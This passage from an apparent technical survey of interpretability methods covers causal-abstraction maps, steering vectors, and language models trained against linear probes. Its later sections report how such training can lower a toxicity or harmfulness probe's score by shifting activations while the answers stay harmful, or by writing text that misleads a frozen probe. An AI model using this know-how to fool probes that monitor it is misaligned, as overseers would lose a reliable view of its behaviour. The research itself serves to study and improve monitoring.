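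Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on the gender task judged suspicious after the same exclusions. All of them came from patches at the last token and involved normally active neurons whose activations were outside their usual ranges. These cases resemble the visible planted pathways, but Liu and Chen call them candidates because the true mechanism is unknown and later layers may react to the detector's own changes.

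In a control test on the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6 percent of those that used in-range pathways. The detector also covers only MLP neurons at the last token. Shortcuts that push single neurons out of range therefore seem rare in these models and tasks, but shortcuts that use unusual combinations of ordinary values could be common and go undetected.

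### Maps more flexible than rotations

DAS normally allows only rotations and reflections, which assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. Some concepts may not fit this assumption. A researcher can replace the rotation with any invertible map φ, applying φ to both activations, swapping some of the resulting numbers, and then applying the inverse of φ to return to the original coordinates.

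Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on φ, a perfect score means nothing. Their theorem says that for any network and any algorithm, some map gives perfect interchange accuracy, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
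- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be matched to the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because every input has its own activation, the map can act roughly like a lookup table. For each combination of base and source, its inverse can send the swapped numbers to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the chosen activation into an output. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

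The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. To test whether training can, the researchers used reversible neural networks as maps and repeated Geiger and colleagues' experiment on pairs of objects. With rotations, interchange accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network under study no longer keeps the proposed variables there in a simple form. With the flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. The most complex map reached more than 80 percent accuracy even when the network under study had random weights.

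The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of choosing between two names. The proposed variable was the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy at every model size, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. These random models do not even meet the theorem's fifth assumption.

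Even after training, accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map for one proposed algorithm for the pairs task, which stores the first object and leaves all other steps to the end. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small, because other tests suggested that the information was present.

### How much flexibility to allow

These results lead to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in some other form, but if they allow arbitrary maps, they can confirm almost any hypothesis. Between these extremes, a more complex map tends to score higher, and there is no agreed way to decide how much of the score is due to the network and how much to the map. Researchers never settled the same question about complex probes.

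Some evidence favors simple maps. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the names task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly before and after that point, while a linear map's score rose with the model's accuracy, so the linear map was much more informative about what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map's score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that it too can learn part of the task.

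Geiger and colleagues had seen a related effect in their original work when they ran ordinary DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. More neurons give the search more random structure to exploit, even when the search is limited to rotations. Comparing results with those from an untrained network of the same size is therefore useful for linear maps as well as flexible ones.

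Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the map case by case, and using a linear one when there is reason to believe the network stores the variable linearly. Testing on unfamiliar inputs also helps, because it exposes maps that have memorized their training examples. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but had low accuracy when all the names were absent from training. Such tests do not expose a dormant pathway, since the MLP direction in GPT-2 kept its effect with new names and new sentence templates.

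## Steering vectors optimized for an effect

A researcher can calculate a steering vector v from recorded activations or train it to produce some effect, and usually multiplies it by a strength m before adding it to the model's activations. The calculation gives a single vector, but many vectors with different directions and lengths can produce the effect that training targets.

### The mean difference

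Researchers usually compute the mean difference from pairs of texts that differ in one behavior, such as the same question followed by a sycophantic answer and by an honest one. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference minimizes a squared error. If d is the difference for one pair and d̄ is the mean difference, then

E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²

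The first term on the right does not depend on v, and the second is zero only when v = d̄. Doubling d̄ adds ‖d̄‖² to the error, so an optimizer can't exploit scale to improve this objective.

The mean difference d̄ also avoids the problem with low-variance axes. If two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the best linear classifier has weights w proportional to Σ⁻¹d̄. Multiplying w by Σ recovers the direction of d̄, so the mean difference describes what the data look like when a probe's output is high.

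Im and Li compared steering methods on seven behaviors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. When steered with the mean difference, the model gave the answer that showed the behavior an average probability of 71 percent, compared with 56 percent for a classifier's weights and 53 percent for the first principal component of the differences. They used separate questions to choose a strength between 0.5 and 3 for each vector, because the length that minimizes squared error does not necessarily steer best.

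Averaging can also hide how much the differences between pairs vary in direction. The differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) have the mean (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each of them. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested 36 behaviors and found that steering was more reliable when the training differences pointed in similar directions. Different prompt formats produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. The formula gives one vector for each dataset, but that vector partly depends on how the researcher wrote the examples.

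### Training a vector to produce an output

A researcher can instead freeze the model and adjust v by gradient descent until chosen texts become more likely. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, and adding v raises the log-odds of the target answer from b to b + g·v, where g is a gradient. The loss is

log(1 + e^−(b + g·v))

This loss keeps falling as v grows along g, so it has no minimum. Any two vectors with the same dot product with g have the same loss. Starting from zero, gradient descent on one example moves v along g, which may lie mostly on quiet axes, like the weights of the two-axis probe. More examples narrow the choice of direction if their gradients differ. In a real network the effect eventually levels off, but nothing in the loss stops training before the activations become abnormal.

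Trained vectors still change behavior much more than mean differences do. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared them on three tests. One measured how often the model chose answers that match a personality trait, and another scored power-seeking in written answers from 0 to 4. The third, AxBench, gives a score from 0 to 2 that combines scores for expressing a concept, following the instruction and writing fluently.

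| Model and test | No steering | Mean difference | Trained on example texts | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trait | 50% | 53% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 9B, power-seeking | 1.87 | 2.95 | 3.30 | 3.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AxBench | 0.495 | 1.055 | 1.449 | 1.648 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trait | 50% | 55% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, power-seeking | 2.24 | 3.17 | 3.58 | 3.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AxBench | 0.471 | 0.995 | 1.580 | 1.650 |

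This does not contradict Im and Li's theorem, which is about distances between activations, not the text the model writes. The AxBench results also show that the trained vectors did not gain their advantage simply by sacrificing fluency.

SPLIT, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, removes some of the reward for endless growth. Let L₊ be the loss on a text that shows the trait and L₋ the loss on a matching text that shows its opposite. SPLIT minimizes

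λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ·max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The last term rewards a vector for making the first text more probable relative to the second, but only until the gap between their losses reaches θ. The other two terms penalize a vector that makes both texts improbable, for example by turning the output into gibberish.

Researchers usually choose a steering vector's strength after training it, which can require sampling hundreds of answers per vector. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a strength α together with the direction v. They start v at a length of about 1 and α at a value proportional to √n, where n is the number of entries in the activation. If the typical size of an entry does not depend on n, the activation's length is also proportional to √n, so αv starts at a fixed fraction of that length. Because α can grow while v shrinks without changing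 their product, their learning rates also have to balance, and Bao and colleagues show that the two rates should be inversely proportional.

They also add the vector only at a few prompt tokens. With joint training, this did better on AxBench than steering every token, which suggests that much of the usual intervention is unnecessary.

### Maximizing a change inside the network

A researcher who has no target behavior in mind can search for vectors that have a large effect of any kind. MELBO, a method from 2024, adds v in an early layer and maximizes the change in a later one. In its simplest form, the problem is

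maximize ‖F(h + v) − F(h)‖ subject to ‖v‖ = R

where h is the early activation and F stands for the layers in between. For a small v, the change is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian, a table that gives the rate at which each later number changes with each earlier one.

Every matrix J has a set of input directions v₁, v₂, … at right angles to one another, called right singular vectors, whose outputs Jv₁, Jv₂, … are also at right angles. J stretches them by factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, so writing v = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … gives

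‖Jv‖² = σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + …, with c₁² + c₂² + … = R²

Since σ₁ is the largest factor, the change is largest when all of v's length is in the first direction. The solution is v = ±Rv₁, which gives a change of σ₁R. Without the limit on length, the linear problem has no maximum, as with the two-axis probe.

Limiting the vector's length fixes its scale but doesn't keep the activation close to natural data. For the two axes with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, suppose J multiplies changes along the first by 1 and along the second by 5. A length limit then selects the second axis, even though natural activations vary little along it. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to 1 would instead select the first axis, because it would allow a change of 10 there, with an effect of 10, but only 0.1 along the second, with an effect of 0.5.

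In a real network, the results depend heavily on R, the length of the steering vector. In the original MELBO experiments, very short vectors did little and very long ones produced gibberish, but for most prompts some length in between gave varied and fluent text. In a later test on Llama 3.2 1B, the outputs became less varied and highly repetitive once R passed a certain value.

In an informal observation, random vectors of the same length usually left the model's answer unchanged or only reworded it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) found the same in a controlled test of mean-difference vectors on four models and seven behaviors. The mean-difference vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of equal length moved it by 0.001. The direction clearly matters, but a strong effect does not show that the model uses that direction on natural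 text, since a vector can activate a silent pathway just as a patch can.

### How close the linear solution comes

If the linear approximation is good enough, these vectors can be found without training. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand find the top singular vectors by power iteration. Basic power iteration starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by JᵀJ and rescales it. Each round multiplies the component along vᵢ by σᵢ², so the component with the largest σᵢ soon dominates. Their version finds several vectors at once in about 15 forward passes.

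Ayyub and Strand compared these vectors with MELBO on Qwen3-14B, using seven evaluations of behavior related to AI risk. The vectors closely matched MELBO on the scores of the possible first tokens, but MELBO did modestly better in generated text. One explanation is that the slope at v = 0 captures most of the immediate effect but less of the effect over a whole answer.

An early test of MELBO had less encouraging results with the same singular vectors, which are the top eigenvectors of 2JᵀJ, the matrix of second derivatives at v = 0 when the objective is the squared change. On one prompt in a 1.8-billion-parameter model, steering with the first few had no interesting effect at any vector length. The linear solution may therefore work only for some models, layers or prompts.

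### From one prompt to others

MELBO can train a vector on a single prompt, and the Jacobian describes the network only around the inputs used to compute it, so a vector's effect could easily reflect a quirk of one text. But two vectors trained on one prompt for Qwen-14B-Chat made the model interpret other, ambiguous questions as being about a game, Minecraft for one vector and Dungeons & Dragons for the other. These two were selected from a run of 32 vectors, most of which did nothing notable.

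Ayyub and Strand found that both MELBO vectors and the singular vectors transferred from one evaluation to another better than mean-difference vectors did. Neither method specifies a behavior in advance, so someone still has to work out what each vector does.

Mean-difference vectors use hundreds of examples and still lose much of their effect in new settings. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language research and tested them on the other topic. In the nine cases where the vector had a clear effect on its original topic, the median vector kept 46.5 percent of that effect on the other topic.

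Free-text responses also showed effects that multiple-choice questions had missed. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction, which looks more like general damage than control of hallucination.

### How capability declines with strength

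Xu and colleagues measured how a vector's wanted and unwanted effects change with its strength m, using pairs of answers that express opposite sides of a trait. They defined preference as the log-odds of one answer over the other, and utility as the log-odds that the model gives either answer instead of some other text. Preference at first changed in proportion to m and then leveled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell in both directions.

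They explain both curves by supposing that activations normally stay in a limited region, and that later layers work less well outside it. The remaining capability on each side of zero is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

where m₀ is the strength at which the activation lies closest to the usual region, and L and p set how quickly capability declines. The fitted formulas are

preference = (a·m + c)·D(m) + b, and utility = c′·D(m) + b′

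For example, let m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, a = 1 and b = c = 0. At strengths of 1, 2 and 4, D is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so the preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Raising the strength from 1 to 4 leaves the preference at 0.8 but removes three quarters of the remaining capability.

The fits were very close, with R² mostly above 0.95. Fine-tuning some of the model's weights and scaling the resulting change gave similar curves, so the decline isn't specific to steering vectors. But the preference formula has up to nine adjustable numbers when it covers both signs of m, and a formula that flexible can fit many smooth curves. Xu and colleagues also did not directly measure the distance to the usual region in these fits. The fits therefore describe the decline well but are weaker evidence for its cause.

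Raj's experiment shows that a strict limit on losses in general performance can leave few usable steering strengths. For each combination of model, behavior and sign, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a set limit, then tested that choice on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, the best choice was not to steer in 32 of 56 combinations, and only 9 of the other 24 kept their effect and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a three-point limit, 40 of 55 did both, and with a five-point limit, 43 of 56 did. Some failures under the one-point limit may only reflect the difficulty of measuring such small losses.

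Steering within the budget still harmed other abilities. At the three-point setting, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6.63 percent on Wikipedia articles. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, but the test had only 64 questions, and 14 of the 56 combinations showed a statistically clear drop. The rise in perplexity is better established, and it correlated strongly with the vector's length relative to the activation (rank correlation 0.82).

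### Keeping the norm fixed

Adding a vector changes both the direction of an activation and its length, or norm. A common way to avoid changing the norm is to rotate the activation toward the steering direction instead. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven language models worked almost as well after every activation was rescaled to length 1, while probes given only the norm were near chance. Almost all the information about these concepts is therefore in the direction.

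Their method lets the researcher set the angle and the norm separately. If x has norm r, s is the steering direction and u is the direction of the part of x at right angles to s, the new activation is

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)·u)

Here γ is the desired cosine similarity with s, and β scales the norm. With β = 1, the norm stays the same.

An activation of length 10 at right angles to s can reach a target of γ = 0.7 by rotation or by addition. Rotation keeps the norm at 10, giving a component of 7 along s and shrinking the perpendicular component from 10 to 7.14. Adding 9.80 along s leaves the perpendicular component at 10 but raises the norm to 14.0. Keeping the norm fixed therefore weakens everything else the activation represents. Rotating and also raising the norm by 20 percent brings the perpendicular component back up to 8.57.

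The measurements follow this pattern. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's and the percentage-point change in the target behavior's score.

| Target cosine γ | Perplexity, same norm / 20% higher | Change in target score, same norm / 20% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 / 1.12 | +1.59 / +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 / 1.69 | +6.03 / +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 / 6.21 | +6.72 / +7.33 |
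| 0.7 | 151.8 / 83.5 | +3.45 / +4.83 |

Strict norm preservation was harmless or slightly better at low strength and clearly worse at high strength. The difference was largest where both versions had ruined the model's predictions and the target score was lower than at γ = 0.3. At γ = 0.3, a more usable setting, the choice of norm hardly mattered, so choosing a smaller angle helps much more than choosing the right norm.

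Rescaling after plain addition also made little difference when every token received the same vector. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that how the change in angle varies between tokens matters too. Adding a fixed vector turns a long activation less than a short one, whereas their rotation brings every token to the same angle.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports a "consistent and sizeable benefit" to fluency from combining three measures: restoring the norm, limiting the activation's dot product with the steering vector, and penalizing repeated text. The combined result doesn't show how much restoring the norm contributed.

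### Minimizing side effects

Many rotated activations have the same norm and the same cosine with the steering direction. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, search among them for the new activation x that minimizes

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where h is the original activation and Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text, which equals the covariance matrix if the mean is zero. Their method, COAST, thus treats changes along busy axes as costly, because many features that the model uses lie there.

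Mahalanobis distance uses Σ⁻¹, so unlike COAST, it penalizes changes on the quiet axes most. In the two-axis example, a change of 1 on the busy axis has a penalty of 100 under COAST and a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.01. On the quiet axis, the two values are swapped. COAST is meant to leave the information in use undisturbed, while a Mahalanobis limit is meant to keep the activation typical. A method based on the data's covariance can therefore push a solution toward the quiet axes, as COAST does, or away from them, as a Mahalanobis limit does.

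Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation below −0.9 between their measure of damage and accuracy on six benchmarks in Qwen2.5-14B. But the data points come from different steering strengths, and stronger steering tends to increase any measure of change, so the correlation doesn't show that weighting by Σ is better than using ordinary distance.

COAST showed little benefit over plain rotation in a direct comparison. Across four models, their average accuracy differed by at most 0.33 percentage points, and rotation was slightly more accurate in two. Perplexity was equal or slightly lower with COAST. Both methods preserve the norm. At the same steering success, COAST was up to 20 points more accurate than plain addition, and rotation probably provides most of that advantage. This result favors norm preservation more than Aparin and Gaintseva's does, though the two studies steered different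 behaviors.

*FishBack* (2026) measures the size of a step by its effect on the model's output. The squared size of a small change δ is δᵀJᵀHJδ, where J is now the Jacobian of the output and H measures how sensitive the output probabilities are. A short step in a direction where activations vary little therefore counts as large if it changes the output a lot. The method takes 30 steps but computes J only once, because recomputing it at each step took about 30 times as much compute and was less accurate.

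### Projecting activations back with a learned model

A covariance matrix describes natural activations only roughly. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) instead trains a diffusion model on one billion activations from ordinary text. After steering, the method mixes the activation with an equal share of random noise, and the diffusion model removes the noise in about 20 steps. The result should be a natural activation that keeps the intended meaning. More noise allows a stronger correction but also erases more of the original.

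At the same strength of effect, the correction improved fluency for sentiment vectors, SAE latents and personality traits. It helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation, which is also when plain addition does the most damage. For one trait in Llama 3.1 8B, a corrected vector at strength 3 was as fluent as an uncorrected one at strength 2. Both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency, so steering this strongly still harmed fluency even with the correction.

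Even without steering, passing ordinary activations through the projection raised the language model's loss by 0.051 in the base model and 0.086 in the chat version. The diffusion model for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3.4 billion parameters, and running it 20 times per token takes roughly eight times as much computation as the language model itself. COAST, by comparison, slowed generation by at most 4 percent.

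The method has the same drawback for interpretability as image generators, because part of the corrected output may come from the diffusion model and not the steering vector.

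## Language models trained on a probe's score

In the searches described so far, the network stayed fixed while an optimizer adjusted an input, a probe, a dictionary or a vector. Some researchers instead train the language model itself on a probe's score, because they want to improve the model and not just describe it. The optimizer can then change both the model's behavior and the activations that the probe scores.

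### Two ways to change the score

Let h_θ(y) be the activation that a model with weights θ computes for an answer y, and let s be the probe's score for that activation. If the model writes the answers itself, the average score is J = E[s(h_θ(y))]. Its gradient has two terms:

∇J = E[s(h_θ(y))·∇log p_θ(y)] + E[∇s(h_θ(y))]

Here p_θ(y) is the probability that the model writes y. The first term changes which answers the model writes, and the second changes the activations it computes for a given answer.

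For example, suppose half of a model's answers are toxic and score +3 on a toxicity probe, while the other half are harmless and score −3. The probe classifies any answer scoring above zero as toxic. If the model stops writing toxic answers, its average score falls from 0 to −3. If its activations instead shift so that every score drops by 4, the average falls to −4. The second change scores better on the objective, although the model writes as many toxic answers as before.

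After the shift, the toxic answers score −1 and the harmless ones −7. The old threshold misses all the toxic answers, but the probe still ranks them above the harmless ones. Researchers measure ranking with the AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The AUC stays at a perfect 1, and a new threshold of −4 would separate the two groups again.

Such shifts also happen when nobody trains against the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) takes a probe from before reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and applies it to models after that training. A positive score was meant to indicate that the model could derive the answer to a problem. After training, the average score in each of ten runs was between +2 and +13 for underivable problems and between +22 and +27 for derivable ones. Both averages were above the old threshold of zero,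 so it no longer separated typical cases, but the AUC was still 0.92 to 0.99.

Ordinary training can also damage a probe's ranking of examples. Jayabahu cites a study in which probes' average AUC on unfamiliar kinds of data fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that never used the probes. A probe's failure after training therefore does not prove that the model learned to evade it.

### Three routes for the training signal

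The most direct way to train a language model on a probe's score is to pass gradients through the probe. This uses the second term of the gradient, which combines how the score changes with the activations and how the activations change with the model's weights. With a linear probe, the easiest way to lower the score is to move every activation against the probe's weight vector, as in the toxicity example.

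The score can also be used as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, the probe scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score enters only as a number, so the update uses the first term. But if the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, those activations can still drift as a side effect, and the scores drift with them.

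The third route is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model as it reads the text that the trained model writes. The score then depends only on the text, so the second term is exactly zero. Training can't improve the score by changing the trained model's activations alone, but it can still do so by making the model write text that misleads the probe.

The frozen network can also be a different model. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its main reward from a linear probe, fitted to 450 responses, on a judge model with 1.7 billion parameters.

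### Gradients through a toxicity probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, passed gradients through a probe while training Gemma 3 1B on 10,000 toxic online comments. They wanted the model to learn from the comments without becoming more toxic itself. Their loss was

L = L_text + λ·p(h)

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the comments, h is the average activation and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic. The probe's weights stayed fixed.

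The comments were also fixed, so the penalty could fall only if the model represented them differently. Any improvement in the model's own writing could only be a side effect, and it was small. Training without the penalty raised the share of toxic replies from 22 to 38 percent. Training with the penalty raised it to 35 percent, which meant three fewer toxic replies on a test with 100 prompts. In a separate comparison, weights λ from 1 to 1,000 gave toxicity rates between 32 and 42 percent, and the rate did not consistently fall as λ grew.

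The probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 when the model was trained without the penalty. A newly trained probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz interpret this as partial evasion, with the information still present but along a slightly different direction. They believe training mostly lowered the scores without changing their order, so a new threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy.

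### Refitting the probe during training

According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), earlier work found that models trained on probe feedback may learn to evade the probe instead of behaving better, depending on the probe, the training algorithm and the constraints. The paper compares probes with fixed weights to probes that researchers refit as the model changes.

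One of its models was a version of Llama 3 8B from which the researchers had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The loss for each token of the model's answers was max(0, 1 + z), where z is the probe's score and positive values mean harmful. A second term penalized changes in the model's responses to ordinary requests.

With a fixed probe, the probe loss fell to zero, but the answers stayed harmful, with harmfulness scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless text had both shifted in the direction opposite to the probe's weight vector, until both were on the harmless side of the threshold. Newly trained probes still distinguished the two groups about as well as before.

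In the other version, the researchers kept training the probe after each update, using the original labeled examples and the model's current activations. A uniform shift in the activations then brings no lasting advantage, because the probe can move its threshold to match. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, and the model's answers became much less harmful.

The loss still did not specify what a good answer looks like. With refitted probes, the model explicitly refused in at most 1 percent of its responses to harmful requests. Many other responses were broken text, and one request about a bomb produced a recipe for chicken fajitas. These responses are harmless, but they are degenerate solutions if the researcher wanted a model that clearly declines.

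Training for honesty worked better. The test questions pressured the model, Qwen3-14B, to contradict what it otherwise said was true. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 when training used one refitted linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 when it used several per layer. The answers stayed coherent and relevant, and often corrected the false premise.

Newly trained honesty probes had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 after this training, almost the same as before. On the pressure questions, a new probe scored 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 on the original model. Training therefore did little damage to the probe, which was already unreliable as a monitor on those questions.

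### Preference pairs chosen by a probe

Wehner and Fritz also tested a method that passes no gradient through the probe. The original model generated five replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and they used a probe's scores to pick the least and most toxic reply to each. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to make the least toxic reply more likely relative to the most toxic one. This is a simple version of the frozen-copy route, because the probe scored all the replies on the original model before training began.

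For comparison, they also let a text classifier choose the pairs. Before training, 23 percent of replies were toxic.

| Who chose the pairs | Toxic replies after training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The held-out probes, which came from the original model and played no part in training, kept working better when a probe had chosen the pairs than when the classifier had. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning the probe's preferences encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads. This explanation is uncertain, because DPO gave the model only pairs of texts in all three cases. The difference must come from which pairs the probe and the classifier chose, or from chance, since each result comes from a single noisy run.

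Using an ensemble of ten probes improved detection after preference training but did not reduce toxicity further. In the experiment with gradients through the probe, the ensemble improved neither. The ten probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, so a lack of variety among the probes does not obviously explain the ensemble's limited benefit. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when researchers can train a new probe afterward.

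They could not determine whether preference training removed the toxic processing inside the model or only stopped it from reaching the output. They chose toxicity because a text classifier can check it easily, so it is also unclear whether the method works for deception, where a probe would be more useful.

### Rewarding corrections of false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy to teach Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims. They work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. Goodfire's summary, also titled *Features as Rewards*, presents the work as the first demonstration of the company's plan to guide training with interpretability, so Goodfire has an interest in the result.

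Checking factual claims is expensive because it usually requires a web search. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 training steps using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about $344,000. Grading them with probes cost about $3,800.

To train the probes, the team first collected Gemma's answers to about 21,000 factual questions. Gemini extracted roughly 5 million claims and labeled 23 percent of them false. The team trained one probe to locate claims in the text and another to estimate whether each was false. They then showed Gemma its false claims and asked it to keep, correct or retract each one. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions, and the team trained two more probes to predict those grades. At this stage, only 15 percent of Gemma's corrections fixed the error without adding a new one.

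Each round of reinforcement learning then had four steps:

1. The model in training wrote answers to factual questions.
2. The frozen copy read the answers, and the first two probes flagged claims that were probably false.
3. For each flagged claim, the model wrote 32 candidate responses, each of which could keep, correct or retract the claim.
4. The frozen copy read the candidates, the other two probes scored the corrections and retractions, and training made the better ones more likely.

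Besides the probe's score, the reward depended on how a copy of Gemma judged each candidate's text. Illegible candidates received −0.2, and those that were vague or kept the claim received zero. Retractions earned at most about two thirds as much as the best corrections, and a penalty was adjusted automatically to target a 60:40 ratio of corrections to retractions. Another term penalized large changes in the model's word probabilities.

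The adjustable penalty was probably necessary to balance corrections and retractions. After 60 steps, the model correctly retracted 49 to 51 percent of the false claims it had caught, but fixed only 2 to 3 percent, fewer than before training. By step 360, it fixed 13 to 20 percent. Without the adjustable penalty, it might well have kept retracting almost everything.

### What the 58 percent includes

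The headline result, a 58 percent reduction in false claims, is for the full system, which still uses the probes after training. When the probes flag a claim, the system pauses the answer, prompts the model for a correction, inserts it and lets the model continue. In the best-performing version, the model writes 32 candidates and the probes help choose one.

The averages below, calculated from the detailed results of three runs, separate these parts. They subtract claims the model successfully corrected or retracted and count every true claim it wrongly changed as a new error.

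| System | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model with inline correction | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model with inline correction | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained model with inline correction, best of 32 | 7.4 | 58% |

The trained model alone accounts for 10 of the 58 points. This improvement is a side effect, because training rewarded the corrections rather than the original answers. The model's answers still contained about 63 claims each, so the improvement did not come from making fewer claims.

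Prasad and colleagues attribute another 35 points to the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. After an early correction, the model no longer builds on the mistake, and it may also become more careful. The remaining 13 points come from the corrected and retracted claims themselves. Much of the overall reduction does not require training, since the original model achieved a 31 percent reduction with the same probes and inline correction. Sampling 32 candidates instead of one added only one or two points for the trained model.

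The probes appear to contain information that the model's written judgments lack. In a test on the original model, a single response handled 17 percent of the caught false claims correctly. Choosing among 256 responses with the probes raised this to 34 percent, while choosing by Gemma's own ratings raised it to only 22 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on the data used to train the reward probes, with inline correction, gave a 39 percent reduction in a single run, compared with 57 percent from reinforcement learning.

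Training also made the model worse at keeping true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. The original model kept 29 to 44 percent of them, while the trained model kept almost none. This happened because keeping a claim earned no reward and most flagged claims were false, so the model could score well by treating every flag as correct. The problem affected about one true claim per answer.

In about 3 percent of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the text. In one answer about the Silverthorne Lumber case, the model retracted its statements by writing that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it wrote.

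Gemini provided the labels for the probes and graded the final system, so the evaluation may repeat mistakes in the labels. The team manually checked more than 500 examples to reduce this risk. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9 percent of the time, which suggests their general quality had not declined.

### Whether the probes still worked

Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. They used the probes to select among 32 candidates, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained model. The selected candidates handled 55 percent of the caught false claims correctly in both cases.

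This is encouraging, but the test could hardly have revealed a problem. A single candidate from the trained model was already right 52 percent of the time, so even a probe that ranked candidates at random would probably have lowered the result by only about three points. The test also checks only the ranking, so it would not detect a shift that changed all the scores by the same amount.

The model had also changed very little. Its word probabilities differed from the original model's by an average KL divergence of less than 0.02 per token. For a similar reason, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) excludes some models trained with reinforcement learning. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the original models, so testing a probe on them could not show whether it still works after a substantial change.

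The probes that flag false claims provide somewhat better evidence. Using each model's own activations, they caught 62 percent of false claims in the original model and 61 percent in the trained one. But training never rewarded the model for raising or lowering those probes' scores, so this shows only that they kept working despite the other changes.

The experiment shows that the model improved its corrections instead of merely learning to write text that misleads the probes, since Gemini graded the results without using the probes. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that evasion could still appear with more training. The experiment did not test Goodfire's conclusion that changing the model's behavior was "far easier than changing representations", because the frozen copy removed any reward for changing the representations.

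### When the text misleads the probe

A small student project at Stanford shows how this can happen. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A linear probe distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.98. They then trained the model with the probe's score as the only reward.

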